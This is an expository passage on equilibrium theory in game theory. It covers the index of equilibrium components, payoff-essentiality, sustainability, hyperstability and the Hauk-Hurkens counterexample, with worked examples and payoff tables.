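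Suppose instead that the payoff at (Out, r) rises by $\delta$. Two equilibria then lie near the component. One is (Out, r). In the other, Player 2 plays r with probability 1/3, and Player 1 plays L with probability $\delta/(1+\delta)$ and Out otherwise. As $\delta$ falls to zero, these equilibria approach the two ends of the component, and if $\delta$ becomes negative, both disappear. Because they appear and disappear together, the index of the component, an integer that counts nearby equilibria with signs, is zero.

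## The index of a component and how it proves essentiality

When the payoff at (Out, r) rises in the entry game, the two equilibria that appear near the component with Out have opposite signs. A function of one variable shows where these signs come from.

### Crossings of the diagonal

Let $f$ be a continuous function from $[0,1]$ to itself. Its fixed points are where its graph meets the diagonal. McLennan (2016), in *The Index +1 Principle*, gives a fixed point the index +1 if the graph passes from above the diagonal to below it as $x$ increases, −1 if it passes from below to above, and 0 if it touches the diagonal and returns to the same side. When the derivative of $x - f(x)$ at the fixed point is not zero, the index is the sign of that derivative.

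We extend the graph horizontally to the left of 0 and to the right of 1 so that we can treat fixed points at the ends of the interval like the others. The extended graph starts above the diagonal and finishes below it, so it crosses downwards exactly once more than it crosses upwards. The indices therefore sum to +1.

A coordination game has all three crossings. Two players each choose L or R, and both receive 1 if they choose the same and 0 otherwise. *On Sustainable Equilibria* computes Nash's map for the case in which both play L with the same probability $x$. For $x$ up to 1/2,

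$$f(x) = \frac{x}{1 + x - 2x^2}.$$

Between 0 and 1/2, R is the better choice, so the map lowers $x$ and its graph lies below the diagonal. Between 1/2 and 1, L is better and the graph lies above the diagonal. The mixed equilibrium at $x = 1/2$ therefore has index −1, and the pure equilibria at 0 and 1 have index +1. At 0 the graph is tangent to the diagonal, so the derivative of $x - f(x)$ is zero and doesn't determine the index, but the direction in which the graph crosses the diagonal does.

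A crossing survives small changes to the graph. If the graph is above the diagonal at one point and below it at another, a small enough change preserves both facts, so the changed graph still crosses the diagonal somewhere in between. This holds for both upward and downward crossings. A fixed point where the graph only touches the diagonal may not survive. In the earlier example $x + (1-x)(x-\tfrac12)^2$, the fixed point at 1/2 has index 0, and raising the graph slightly there removes it.

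### From crossings to determinants

For a game, $f$ maps profiles to profiles, and the Jacobian of $\sigma - f(\sigma)$ replaces the derivative. If this matrix is nonsingular at an isolated equilibrium, the index is the sign of its determinant.

The calculation is easier at an equilibrium that gives every pure strategy positive probability, because differences in payoff can then replace $\sigma - f(\sigma)$, as Pahl (2026) proves in *Index and Robustness of Mixed Equilibria*. Suppose that two players have two strategies each and play their first strategies with probabilities $x$ and $y$. Let $D_1(y)$ and $D_2(x)$ be the advantages of the first strategy over the second for Players 1 and 2. A positive advantage pushes a player's probability up, so the displacement has the opposite sign, and the index is the sign of

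$$\det\begin{pmatrix} 0 & -D_1' \\ -D_2' & 0 \end{pmatrix} = -D_1' D_2'.$$

In the coordination game, the advantages are $2y-1$ and $2x-1$. The determinant is −4, so the index is −1, as before. In matching pennies, the advantages are $4y-2$ and $2-4x$. The determinant is 16, so the index is +1. The signs differ because both players want to match in the coordination game, while in matching pennies one player wants to match and the other wants to differ.

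These formulas don't apply to a component with infinitely many equilibria. The index of such a component is the sum of the indices of the equilibria close to it in a nearby regular game. This sum is the same for every regular game close enough to the original. In one dimension, this is because the signed number of crossings between two points depends only on which side of the diagonal the graph is on at each point.

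In the one-player tie between A and B, a small bonus for either action leaves one strict equilibrium, so the component has index +1. In the entry game, a small payoff change can produce two equilibria near the component with Out, a strict one with index +1 and a mixed one with index −1, so that component has index zero.

In one dimension, an isolated fixed point can only have index −1, 0 or +1. Pahl proves that in three-player games, by contrast, an isolated equilibrium in which every strategy has positive probability can have any integer as its index.

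### Working rules

A few rules often make it unnecessary to compute determinants or perturb payoffs. A strict equilibrium has index +1. Near it, each player's only best reply is the equilibrium strategy, so the best-reply map is constant. The Jacobian of $\sigma$ minus that constant is the identity matrix, which has determinant 1.

The indices of a game's components sum to +1, as in one dimension. We can turn any map from the set of profiles to itself into a constant map by averaging the two and gradually increasing the constant map's weight to 1. The total index stays the same throughout, and a constant map has index +1, so the original map's total index is also +1.

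Stefano Demichelis and Fabrizio Germano proved in 2000 that the indices also don't depend on the choice of map, as long as the map varies continuously with payoffs and profiles and its fixed points are the equilibria of each game. Adding or deleting redundant strategies doesn't change the indices either. McLennan shows that deleting strategies that are inferior replies at every equilibrium of a component leaves that component's index unchanged.

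In the entry game, the strict equilibrium (L, ℓ) has index +1. The indices of all components sum to +1, so the only other component, the one with Out, must have index zero, and we don't need to perturb the game to find this. In the market game where entering always lowers Player 1's payoff, all the equilibria form one component, so its index is +1.

The part of the entry game that follows entry is a coordination game with payoffs 3, 1 at (L, ℓ) and 1, 3 at (R, r). On its own, it has two strict equilibria, each with index +1, and a mixed equilibrium with index −1. The component with Out does not have the +1 index of (R, r), even though a plan to play r keeps Player 1 from entering. *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection* explains that when the payoffs at the ends of a tree are generic, the index of a component is the product of two numbers. The first comes from the game that remains after deleting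 every path the equilibria do not use, and is always +1 or −1. The second depends on the players' best replies off the equilibrium paths. For Out, the second number is zero, so the component's index is zero.

Every equilibrium of a regular game has index +1 or −1, so the sum rule gives another proof that the number of equilibria is odd. Pure equilibria of a regular game are strict, so each has index +1. A regular game with $k$ pure equilibria therefore has at least $k-1$ mixed equilibria of index −1, since the indices must sum to +1.

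### The graph of equilibria

The index also has a geometric meaning in the space of games. Kohlberg and Mertens proved in 1986 that the graph of the equilibrium correspondence is homeomorphic to the space of games, a result that *Fast Algorithms for Rank-1 Bimatrix Games* (2018) restates before adapting it to games of low rank. "Homeomorphic" means that there is a continuous one-to-one map from one onto the other with a continuous inverse, so the graph is a copy of the space of games that may bend and fold but has no tears or holes.

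Govindan and Wilson, in *Characterization of Hyperstability*, use a version that keeps a game $G$ fixed and gives each player a bonus for each of their own pure strategies, whatever the others do. Let $g$ be the list of bonuses, and let $G(\sigma)$ list what each pure strategy earns against $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is an equilibrium of the game with bonuses $g$, define

$$\theta(g, \sigma) = \sigma + G(\sigma) + g.$$

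The single point $z = \theta(g,\sigma)$ contains enough information to recover both the game and the equilibrium. For each player $n$, the difference $z_n - \sigma_n$ is the list of payoffs, bonuses included. The strategy $\sigma_n$ is the mixed strategy nearest to $z_n$ exactly when

$$(\tau_n - \sigma_n)\cdot(z_n - \sigma_n) \le 0$$

for every mixed strategy $\tau_n$. This inequality also means that $\tau_n$ earns no more than $\sigma_n$, which is the equilibrium condition. So $\sigma$ is the profile nearest to $z$, and $g = z - \sigma - G(\sigma)$.

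The coordination game shows how the graph folds. Give both players a bonus $g$ for L, and again let both play L with probability $x$. The advantage of L is then $2x - 1 + g$. A one-dimensional version of $\theta$ adds this advantage to $x$, giving $z = 3x - 1 + g$, and the equilibrium $x$ is the point between 0 and 1 that is nearest to $z$. Solving for the bonus gives

$$g = \begin{cases} z+1 & \text{if } z \le 0,\\ 1-2z & \text{if } 0 \le z \le 1,\\ z-2 & \text{if } z \ge 1.\end{cases}$$

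As $z$ increases, we move along the graph of equilibria. At first both players choose R and $g$ rises to 1. Then $g$ falls to −1 while the players mix, and rises again while both choose L. The graph passes over the original game, where $g = 0$, three times. There $g$ is rising at $z = -1$, falling at $z = 1/2$ and rising at $z = 2$, which matches the indices +1, −1 and +1.

The projection sends each pair of a game and an equilibrium to the game. Its local degree at a component is a signed count of the equilibria that a nearby regular game has close to the component. An equilibrium counts as +1 if the projection preserves orientation there and −1 if it reverses orientation. This degree equals the component's index. *Polytope-form games and Index/Degree Theories for Extensive-form games* (2022) assigns the degree to whole components, which is often necessary for extensive-form games.

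The structure theorem gives another proof that the indices sum to +1. The points $z$ and $g$ differ by $\sigma + G(\sigma)$, which stays bounded. The projection is therefore close to the identity map far from the origin, so it has the same total degree as the identity, +1.

Equilibria disappear at the folds. At $g = 1$, the equilibrium in which both players choose R merges with the mixed one. The merged equilibrium has index $+1 - 1 = 0$, and it vanishes if the bonus rises any further.

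### Why a nonzero index is enough

Ritzberger proved in 1994 that every component with nonzero index is payoff-essential. The proof below follows Govindan and Wilson.

Let $C$ be a component of a game $G$ with index $d \ne 0$, and let $\varepsilon > 0$ be the required tolerance. Since the components of $G$ are a positive distance apart, we can choose an open set $U$ that contains $C$, lies within $\varepsilon$ of $C$, and has no other equilibria of $G$ inside it or on its boundary.

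No profile on the boundary of $U$ is an equilibrium, so at each of them some player could gain by switching to a pure strategy. The largest such gain varies continuously with the profile. Since the boundary is closed and bounded, the largest gain has a positive minimum $m$ there.

Let $G'$ be a game in which every payoff differs from that in $G$ by less than $m/2$. The gain from a given switch is a difference of two expected payoffs, so it changes by less than $m$. At every profile on the boundary, the switch that gained at least $m$ in $G$ is still profitable in $G'$. So $G'$ has no equilibrium on the boundary either.

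As the payoffs change along a straight line from those of $G$ to those of $G'$, every game on the way stays within $m/2$ of $G$, so none has an equilibrium on the boundary of $U$. Equilibria inside $U$ may move, split, merge or cancel, but none can cross the boundary, so the total index inside $U$ remains $d$. If $G'$ had no equilibrium in $U$, that total would be zero. Since $d$ is not zero, $G'$ has an equilibrium in $U$, and hence within $\varepsilon$ of $C$.

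The proof also gives an explicit bound. For the mixed equilibrium of the coordination game, let $U$ be the square of profiles in which both probabilities are within $\varepsilon$ of 1/2. On the boundary of $U$, the largest gain from deviating is smallest at two corners, where it equals $m = \varepsilon - 2\varepsilon^2$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this is 0.08, so payoff changes below half of this, 0.04, leave an equilibrium within 0.1 of the old one. The bound is smaller than necessary, since solving the indifference conditions directly shows that changes up to 0.1 are safe, but finding it does not require solving the perturbed games.

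### When the index is zero

For maps, the converse also holds. O'Neill's work on essential sets implies that if a component of fixed points has index zero, there are maps arbitrarily close to the original with no fixed points near the component. A component is therefore topologically essential exactly when its index is nonzero. In two or more dimensions, O'Neill's theorem also lets us choose the fixed points of a nearby map and their indices. Given any finite set of points in a component, and integers assigned to them that add up to the component's index, some nearby map has exactly those points as its fixed points near the component, with the assigned integers as their indices.

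Govindan, Laraki and Pahl (2023), in *O'Neill's Theorem for Games*, point out that this does not transfer directly to payoffs, because the map without fixed points may not be the Nash map of any game. Hauk and Hurkens's counterexample has a payoff-essential component with index zero.

In some cases an index of zero does rule out payoff-essentiality. Pahl considers isolated equilibria in which every strategy has positive probability and the Jacobian has full rank or one less. Such an equilibrium has index −1, 0 or +1, and it is payoff-essential exactly when the index is not zero. In three-player games with two strategies per player, every isolated equilibrium that gives all strategies positive probability meets the rank condition, so the result applies to all of them.

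One of Pahl's examples, due to E. Solan and O. N. Solan, has such an equilibrium at even mixing. Let $z$, $x$ and $y$ be the amounts by which Players 1, 2 and 3 raise the probability of their first strategy above 1/2. The indifference conditions for the three players are

$$x - y + xy = 0, \qquad y - z + yz = 0, \qquad z - x + zx = 0.$$

The linear parts of these equations add up to zero, so the Jacobian is singular. But the last two equations give $y = z/(1+z)$ and $x = z/(1-z)$. Substituting these into the first turns its left side into

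$$\frac{3z^2}{1-z^2},$$

which touches zero at $z = 0$ without crossing it. The index is therefore zero. A small bonus for Player 1's first strategy adds a positive constant to this expression, so the first condition has no solution nearby and the equilibrium disappears.

### Essential equilibria that players leave

A nonzero index guarantees that every nearby game has an equilibrium near the component, but not that players will stay near the component. The mixed equilibrium of the coordination game is regular and so essential. If both players become slightly more likely to choose L, L becomes the better choice for both, and any adjustment towards higher payoffs moves them further from the equilibrium. The two pure equilibria are also essential, so essentiality doesn't distinguish them from the mixed one, but the sign of the index does.

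McLennan's index +1 principle combines a hypothesis about behaviour with a theorem. The hypothesis is that people will not keep returning to an isolated equilibrium unless it is stable under some natural process of adjustment. In a natural process, players never change their mixed strategies in a direction that lowers their own expected payoff, and they stop adjusting only at Nash equilibria. The theorem, which Demichelis and Ritzberger proved in 2003, is that an isolated equilibrium has index +1 if it is stable under such a process.

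The proof of the theorem takes weighted averages of the given process and the one that follows Nash's map. Every such average is also natural, so averaging creates no new resting points, and the equilibrium has the same index under both processes. If the equilibrium is stable, the given process eventually moves every nearby point very close to it. The process then behaves like a constant map, which has index +1.

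The evidence for the behavioural half is favourable but indirect, since McLennan knows of no experiment designed to test the principle. Cooper and colleagues (1990) had seven groups of eleven people each play a different coordination game for 22 rounds, and every group converged to a pure equilibrium. Cox and colleagues (2001) studied a battle of the sexes, a coordination game in which the players prefer different outcomes. Play often converged to a pure equilibrium when the same two people kept meeting, but not when partners changed. McLennan considers 15 rounds, the length of their experiment, too few for the result to count as evidence for the mixed equilibrium.

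An index of +1 does not guarantee stability. Suppose the two players have three strategies each and again receive 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. The three pure equilibria have index +1. Each of the three equilibria that mix two strategies has index −1, because the third strategy is an inferior reply and deleting it gives the previous game. By the sum rule, the equilibrium that mixes evenly over all three strategies has index $1 - 3 + 3 = +1$. But if both players shift slightly from this equilibrium towards the same strategy, their common payoff rises above its equilibrium value of 1/3. Natural adjustment never lowers this payoff, so it cannot return them to the equilibrium.

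Du (2026), in *A Note on Learnable Nash Equilibrium*, proves that such cases are exceptional in one setting. In almost every symmetric two-player game in which a single population adjusts its behaviour, every symmetric equilibrium with index +1 is stable under some natural process. The index here counts only symmetric equilibria. Du chooses the process to suit the equilibrium, and with three strategies it may have to spiral inwards, moving mostly at right angles to the direction in which payoffs rise. The result therefore shows that stability is possible, but gives little reason to expect real players to adjust in that way.

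For components with more than one equilibrium, the theorem requires the index to equal the component's Euler characteristic, which is +1 for a point or a convex set and 0 for a circle. A stable component can therefore have index zero. McLennan describes a family of games, studied by Dieter Balkenborg and Dries Vermeulen, in which players fail only if they all do the same thing. In the smallest case with a circle of equilibria, two players each choose one of three rooms, and both receive 1 if the rooms differ and 0 otherwise. The equilibria in which they never meet form the circle. Near this circle, a standard evolutionary process raises the common payoff until the players no longer meet, so the circle is stable.

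The circle is nevertheless not payoff-essential. Suppose the rooms are numbered 1, 2 and 3, with 1 following 3, and each player gets a small bonus for choosing the room that follows the other's. Whenever the players are in different rooms, at least one of them now wants to switch. In the only equilibrium left, each player chooses every room with equal probability, so they meet a third of the time. But a stable set attracts play even after a small change in the process, so the players keep moving from room to room near the old circle and still rarely meet, even though no equilibria remain there.

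### Sustainable equilibria

Roger Myerson proposed another way to separate the equilibria of a coordination game. In a society where people have often played such a game, either pure equilibrium can become the custom, but the mixed one cannot. Josef Hofbauer formalized this idea by calling an equilibrium sustainable if it is the only equilibrium of some game obtained by adding or deleting strategies that are inferior replies to it. *On Sustainable Equilibria* proves that a regular equilibrium is sustainable if and only if its index is +1.

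The paper shows that adding one strategy per player is enough to make a strict equilibrium the game's only equilibrium. In the coordination game with two strategies, for example, adding a strategy x for Player 1 and a strategy y for Player 2 can make (L, L) the only equilibrium.

| | L | R | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| **L** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1/2 |
| **R** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | −2, 2 |
| **x** | 1/2, 0 | 2, −2 | −1, −1 |

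Player 1 always does better with x than with R, and Player 2 always does better with y than with R. Once we eliminate R for both players, L is always better than x for Player 1 and better than y for Player 2, so only (L, L) remains.

Such additions cannot make the mixed equilibrium unique. Adding or deleting inferior replies leaves its index at −1, but a game's only equilibrium must have index +1 by the sum rule.

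In the other direction, if an equilibrium has index +1, the indices of all the others sum to zero. The proof can therefore remove their fixed points by changing the map away from the chosen equilibrium, and it then adds strategies to obtain a game with no other equilibria. The map of the first coordination game shows why the sign matters. One can keep only the fixed point at $x = 1$ by leaving the map unchanged from 2/3 onwards and setting it to 0.7 everywhere to the left. The same cannot be done for the fixed point at 1/2, because the graph is below the diagonal just to the left of 1/2 but must start on or above it at 0, so there is always another fixed point to the left of 1/2.

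Every regular game has a sustainable equilibrium because the indices of its equilibria sum to +1. Sustainability is weaker than stability under adjustment. In the coordination game with three strategies, for example, adding three strategies for Player 2 makes equal mixing over the original strategies the unique equilibrium of the larger game, but no natural process would lead players of the original game back to it.

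## A component that is essential in one game but not in an equivalent game

Every component with nonzero index is payoff-essential. In 1997 Govindan and Wilson conjectured that, conversely, every payoff-essential component has nonzero index, as is true for maps. Von Schemde explains in *A Geometric-Combinatorial Approach to Index and Stability in Bimatrix Games* why this mattered to theorists who derive rules for selecting equilibria from axioms about rational decisions. Robustness to small changes in arbitrary maps is a questionable axiom if it demands more than robustness to small changes in payoffs. Hauk and Hurkens refuted the conjecture in 2002 with a two-player game.

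### An essential component with index zero

Player 1 can choose Out, which gives both players 0, or enter by choosing T, M or B.

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **T** | 5, 4 | −15, 0 | −11, 2 |
| **B** | −1, 2 | −21, −2 | 1, 3 |
| **M** | −23, 0 | −1, 8 | 3, 1 |

Without Out, the game has five equilibria, which give Player 1 payoffs of 5, −1, −7, −25/3 and −1/3. If Player 1 enters with positive probability in an equilibrium of the full game, play after entry must be one of these five and give Player 1 at least 0. Only (T, L) does, and its index is +1 because it is strict. In all other equilibria, Player 1 chooses Out for certain. These equilibria form a single component, which has index zero by the sum rule.

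Let $l$, $c$ and $r$ be the probabilities with which Player 2 plays L, C and R. Out is a best reply when none of the other rows earns more than 0:

$$5l - 15c - 11r \le 0, \qquad -l - 21c + r \le 0, \qquad -23l - c + 3r \le 0.$$

The mixtures that satisfy these inequalities fill a hexagon inside the triangle of Player 2's strategies. Hauk and Hurkens label its corners P1 to P6.

Suppose that after Out, Player 2 receives small bonuses $\varepsilon_1$ for L, $\varepsilon_2$ for C and $\varepsilon_3$ for R, any of which may be negative. We can ignore other payoff changes because they only slightly shift the corners and the conditions on the bonuses. For each corner, the table below lists the rows that earn exactly 0 and the bonuses for which the changed game has an equilibrium where Player 2 plays that corner's mixture and Player 1 almost always chooses Out.

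| Corner | $(l, c, r)$ | Rows that tie with Out | Equilibrium exists when |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | (3/4, 1/4, 0) | T | $\varepsilon_2 \ge \varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2 \ge 2\varepsilon_3$ |
| P2 | (11/16, 0, 5/16) | T | $\varepsilon_3 \ge \varepsilon_1$ and $2\varepsilon_3 \ge \varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2$ |
| P3 | (1/2, 0, 1/2) | B | $\varepsilon_1 \ge \varepsilon_3$ and $5\varepsilon_1 \ge \varepsilon_2 + 4\varepsilon_3$ |
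| P4 | (31/282, 10/282, 241/282) | M and B | $5\varepsilon_1 \ge \varepsilon_2 + 4\varepsilon_3$ and $7\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2 \ge 8\varepsilon_3$ |
| P5 | (0, 3/4, 1/4) | M | $\varepsilon_3 \ge \varepsilon_2$ and $8\varepsilon_3 \ge 7\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2$ |
| P6 | (0, 1, 0) | none | $\varepsilon_2 \ge \varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2 \ge \varepsilon_3$ |

The first row is easy to check. At P1, Player 2 mixes L and C, and T ties with Out, so Player 1 can play T with some probability $t$ and Out otherwise. Player 2 then earns $4t + (1-t)\varepsilon_1$ from L and $(1-t)\varepsilon_2$ from C. These are equal when

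$$t = \frac{\varepsilon_2 - \varepsilon_1}{4 + \varepsilon_2 - \varepsilon_1},$$

which is a probability only if $\varepsilon_2 \ge \varepsilon_1$. Player 2 must also have no reason to switch to R, which earns $2t + (1-t)\varepsilon_3$. Substituting $t$ turns this requirement into $\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2 \ge 2\varepsilon_3$. If C gets a bonus of 0.04 and the other two strategies get nothing, then $t$ is about 0.0099. L and C both earn about 0.040, while R earns about 0.020.

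The table shows an equilibrium at P3 if L has the largest bonus, at P6 if C does, and at P2 if R does. The component is therefore payoff-essential even though its index is zero, contrary to the conjecture.

### How the index can cancel

A bonus for a single strategy always leaves two equilibria near the component, one with index +1 and the other with index −1. They lie at P3 and P4 if the bonus is for L, at P1 and P6 if it is for C, and at P2 and P5 if it is for R. In the earlier entry game with two columns, changing the sign of the bonus removed such a pair, but here another pair is present whenever a change in the bonuses removes one.

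We can see why by following the conditions around the hexagon. Only the differences between the bonuses matter, so we can set $\varepsilon_2 = 0$ and plot the other two in a plane. Each corner has an equilibrium for bonuses in a certain range of directions. From P1 through P2 to P3, these ranges join up and sweep clockwise through about 399 degrees, a little more than a full turn. From P4 through P5 to P6, they sweep back by the same amount. The net turn is zero, which is the index of the component, but each half of the hexagon covers every direction by itself.

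Out together with P1, P2 and P3 is therefore an essential set, and so is Out together with P4, P5 and P6. Hauk and Hurkens find two more: Out with P2, P3 and P6, and Out with P3, P5 and P6. All four sets are minimal, and each consists of three separate points, although the component is connected. An analyst who accepted one of these sets as the solution would have to explain why Player 2 might use any of three quite different mixtures but nothing in between.

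### Redundant strategies and hyperstability

The same thing happens in the one-player tie between A and B, where the two pure choices form a minimal essential set. Suppose we add a third pure strategy, H, which is to toss a fair coin to choose between A and B. The player could already do this, so H adds nothing, and its payoff is 1, the same as for A and B. But if we raise H's payoff slightly, the only equilibrium is to play H. This amounts to playing A with probability 1/2, so no equilibrium remains near either pure choice.

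A pure strategy is redundant if it gives every player the same payoffs as another of the same player's pure or mixed strategies, whatever the other players do. We can delete redundant strategies from a game one at a time until none are left. Govindan and Wilson note that the resulting game is always the same apart from the names of the strategies. Two games are equivalent if this procedure reduces them to the same game. To compare their equilibria, we replace each redundant strategy with the mixture it duplicates.

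Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens introduced hyperstability in their 1986 paper. A component is hyperstable if it is payoff-essential in every equivalent game. Kohlberg and Mertens used the term "hyperstable set" for minimal closed sets with this property, and they proved that every finite game has a hyperstable component. The bound on the size of payoff changes may depend on the equivalent game, whereas uniform hyperstability requires one bound for all equivalent games. In the one-player tie, only the whole interval of mixtures is hyperstable, because we could have added any other mixture instead of the fair coin.

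Invariance is the requirement that equivalent games have equivalent solutions. It is meant to rule out what Govindan and Wilson call presentation effects. For example, players can toss coins whether or not the payoff table has a separate row for a coin toss, so a prediction that depended on including that row would be hard to defend.

There is also a more practical argument for hyperstability. Suppose a player has an option whose payoffs are almost the same as those of some mixture of the listed strategies. A modeller would probably leave it out as superfluous. The true game is then a small perturbation of an equivalent game, and may not resemble any small perturbation of the game in the table. Hyperstability protects the prediction against this kind of omission, while payoff-essentiality protects it only against errors in the listed payoffs.

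The same fact can be used to argue against the requirement. In the one-player tie, the player gets the bonus for choosing the coin toss as H, but not for carrying out the same toss by mixing A and B. No payoff error in the original table could have this effect. If an analyst is confident that the list of strategies is complete and that players care only about the final choice, such a perturbation does not represent a possible error. Invariance requires only that H make no difference when its payoffs exactly match those of the mixture, while hyperstability also requires the prediction to survive when they differ slightly. *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection* has to strengthen its invariance axioms to characterise essential outcomes, and treats this as a shortcoming of essentiality compared with stability, a criterion based on small mistakes in play.

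### One added strategy removes the component

Hauk and Hurkens add to their game a pure strategy $z$ for Player 2, which copies the mixture of L with probability 61/81 and C with probability 20/81. They then raise only Player 2's payoff at (Out, $z$), from 0 to a small $\delta > 0$. The new column is as follows.

| | $z$ |
|---|---|
| **Out** | 0, $\delta$ |
| **T** | 5/81, 244/81 |
| **B** | −481/81, 82/81 |
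| **M** | −1423/81, 160/81 |

The only equilibrium of this game is (T, L), however small $\delta$ is. First consider an equilibrium in which Player 2 does not use R. M and B earn less than 0 against each of the other columns, so Player 1 uses only T and Out. Against both of these rows, $z$ is better than C, so Player 2 uses only L and $z$. T earns more than 0 against L and slightly more than 0 against $z$, so Player 1 plays T, and Player 2 replies with L.

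Now suppose Player 2 does use R. Player 1 must then use Out, because (T, L) is the only equilibrium without Out that gives Player 1 at least 0. Every row Player 1 uses must therefore give exactly 0. If T were one of these rows, Player 2's mixture would lie on the edge of the hexagon between P1 and P2, where M and B give less than 0, so Player 1 would use only T and Out. But $z$ is better than R against both T and Out, so Player 2 would not use R, which contradicts the assumption.

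That leaves Out, M and B. An even mixture of R and $z$ does better than L against all three, so Player 2 uses only C, R and $z$. Player 1 must use B, since otherwise $z$ would be better than R. Player 1 must also use M, since otherwise R would be better than C and Player 2 would mix only R and $z$. But at the mixture of R and $z$ where B earns 0, M earns about 0.04, so Player 1 would switch to M.

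Both M and B must therefore earn exactly 0, which happens only at P4, where Player 2 plays L 3.1 times as often as C. But Player 2 can now play L only through $z$, which puts 3.05 times as much probability on L as on C. Adding C or R cannot raise that ratio, so Player 2 cannot reach P4, and no such equilibrium exists.

The ratio of L to C in $z$ must be above 3, so that T is profitable against $z$, and below 3.1, so that P4 cannot be reached.

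The component with Out is thus payoff-essential, but it is not hyperstable and contains no hyperstable set. Klaus Ritzberger and Jörgen Weibull had claimed in 1995 that every essential set contains one. *A sufficient condition for invariance of essential components* (1996) proves that a nonzero index stays nonzero when one adds a redundant strategy, so only a component with index zero can fail in this way. *Robust Equilibria in Generic Extensive form Games* recounts that Hauk and Hurkens then revised the conjecture by replacing "essential" with "hyperstable".

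Finding a mixture such as $z$ takes calculations specific to each game. *Games, Fair and Square* (Anand Kumar, 2026) instead uses exact copies of L and C. Adding copies with a bonus after Out does not by itself remove all equilibria with Out, so the paper also adds a third player, who plays a scaled-down variant of matching pennies against Player 2. In the equilibrium of that game, Player 2 uses the two copies in the ratio 61 to 20, and together they replace $z$. In general, the method needs further players to keep Player 2 indifferent between the copies. It avoids the need for a pure strategy that stands for a lottery, but adding players goes beyond the equivalence that Kohlberg and Mertens had in mind. In this example, the ratio 61 to 20 is also still built into the third player's game.

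### A component that seems to need two added strategies

An appendix to the 2004 draft of Govindan and Wilson's *Characterization of Hyperstability* contains a second game with these properties.

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **T** | 1, 1 | −3, 0 | −3, 0 |
| **M** | −2, 0 | −1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **B** | −1, 0 | −2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Again, the mixtures that make Out a best reply fill a hexagon. In the same order as before, its corners are

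$$\left(\tfrac34, \tfrac14, 0\right),\ \left(\tfrac34, 0, \tfrac14\right),\ \left(\tfrac12, 0, \tfrac12\right),\ \left(\tfrac15, \tfrac15, \tfrac35\right),\ \left(0, \tfrac12, \tfrac12\right),\ (0, 1, 0).$$

The conditions are simpler than in Hauk and Hurkens's game, because only the largest bonus matters. There are equilibria at P3 and P4 if L has the largest bonus, at P1 and P6 if C has it, and at P2 and P5 if R has it. The component with Out is therefore payoff-essential, and its index is zero.

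Govindan and Wilson's numerical experiments suggested that adding a single redundant strategy for Player 2 is not enough to remove this component. After every small perturbation, they still found equilibria near it, usually two or four. The method that worked for the first game fails here. T is profitable against an added strategy only if that strategy plays L with probability above 3/4. Such a strategy plays L more often than C, so Player 2 can mix it with C and R to reach P4, where L and C are equally likely. This gives an equilibrium if only the added strategy has a bonus.

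Govindan and Wilson solve this by adding two strategies, each with a small bonus. The first lies just outside the hexagon, where T is slightly profitable, and has the larger bonus. The second lies inside the hexagon and plays L and C about equally often. They found both by plotting how the nearby equilibria change as a single added strategy varies. The plot has two folds, and each strategy lies slightly beyond one of them.

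The table in the draft needs correcting. The first added strategy plays L, C and R with probabilities 0.7525, 0.245 and 0.0025, and the second with probabilities 0.497, 0.497 and 0.006. Against the second, the draft gives B a payoff of 1.485, but these probabilities yield

$$-0.497 - 2(0.497) + 0.006 = -1.485.$$

The minus sign is needed to put the second strategy inside the hexagon. The table also omits the bonuses, listing 0 for both strategies after Out. If we take the probabilities as exact, no choice of bonuses with the first larger than the second works. When the second bonus is at least about two thirds of the first, there is an equilibrium at P4 in which Player 2 mixes the second strategy with R. When the second bonus is smaller than that, Player 2 can reach P4 with the first strategy, C and R.

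A slight shift of the second strategy towards C repairs the example. Let it play L, C and R with probabilities 0.4968, 0.4978 and 0.0054, and let the bonuses after Out be $\delta$ for the first strategy and $0.998\delta$ for the second. No equilibrium of this game uses Out, for any $\delta > 0$:

- If Player 1 uses only Out, or only Out and T, Player 2 uses nothing but L and the first added strategy. T is profitable against both, so Player 1 would abandon Out.
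- If Player 1 uses M but not B, Player 2 has no reason to play R. M loses against every other column, so Player 1 would not use it.
- If Player 1 uses B but not M, Player 2 mixes R with the second added strategy. Where B breaks even against this mixture, M is slightly profitable.
- If Player 1 uses both M and B, Player 2 must be at P4. The second strategy contains less L than C, so Player 2 needs the first one as well. But whenever the first strategy earns as much as R, the second earns more than either.

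Player 1 cannot combine T with M or B, because M and B lose wherever T breaks even. The game still has equilibria in which Player 1 enters, such as (T, L), but they are all far from the component. Govindan and Wilson remark that their procedure suggests an algorithm, although their general theorem does not indicate how to formulate one. They also do not prove that one added strategy is too few, which is an observation from experiments.

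### Why redundant strategies make a difference

Payoffs in a finite game are multilinear, meaning that each player's expected payoff is linear in any one player's probabilities when the others' stay fixed. This limits the effect of payoff perturbations. In the one-player tie, changing the payoffs of A and B tilts a straight line, which puts its highest point at one end. The bonus for H raises the middle, so the best payoff available at each probability of A forms two straight segments with a peak at 1/2. We can approximate any small concave change to the payoff by adding more mixtures with suitable bonuses.

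In the outside-option games, the three bonuses after Out are fixed numbers. Suppose they could instead vary with Player 2's mixture. On the boundary of the hexagon, we could choose bonuses in the direction opposite to those that would produce an equilibrium there. These directions turn one way and then back by the same amount, so we could extend the choice continuously over the inside of the hexagon without ever making the three bonuses equal. No mixture would then be part of an equilibrium with Out under its own bonuses. At a mixture inside the hexagon that uses all three columns, Player 1 strictly prefers Out, so Player 2 would be willing to mix only if the bonuses were equal. If the directions made a net turn, as they do when the index isn't zero, every extension would make the bonuses equal somewhere inside, and we could not remove the component this way.

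A payoff table with one row for Out cannot produce bonuses of this kind, because Player 2's payoff from L after Out does not depend on how often Player 2 plays L. A table with several copies of Out can produce them, because tiny payoff differences make Player 1 prefer one copy against some of Player 2's mixtures and another copy against others. Each copy can give Player 2 different bonuses, so the bonuses change with Player 2's mixture.

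For some components, the argument works only with copies of Out. Von Schemde constructs a two-player game whose outside-option component has index zero and remains payoff-essential in every equivalent game without a duplicate of Out, no matter how many mixtures like $z$ are added. Once the table contains enough copies of Out, a small perturbation removes the component.

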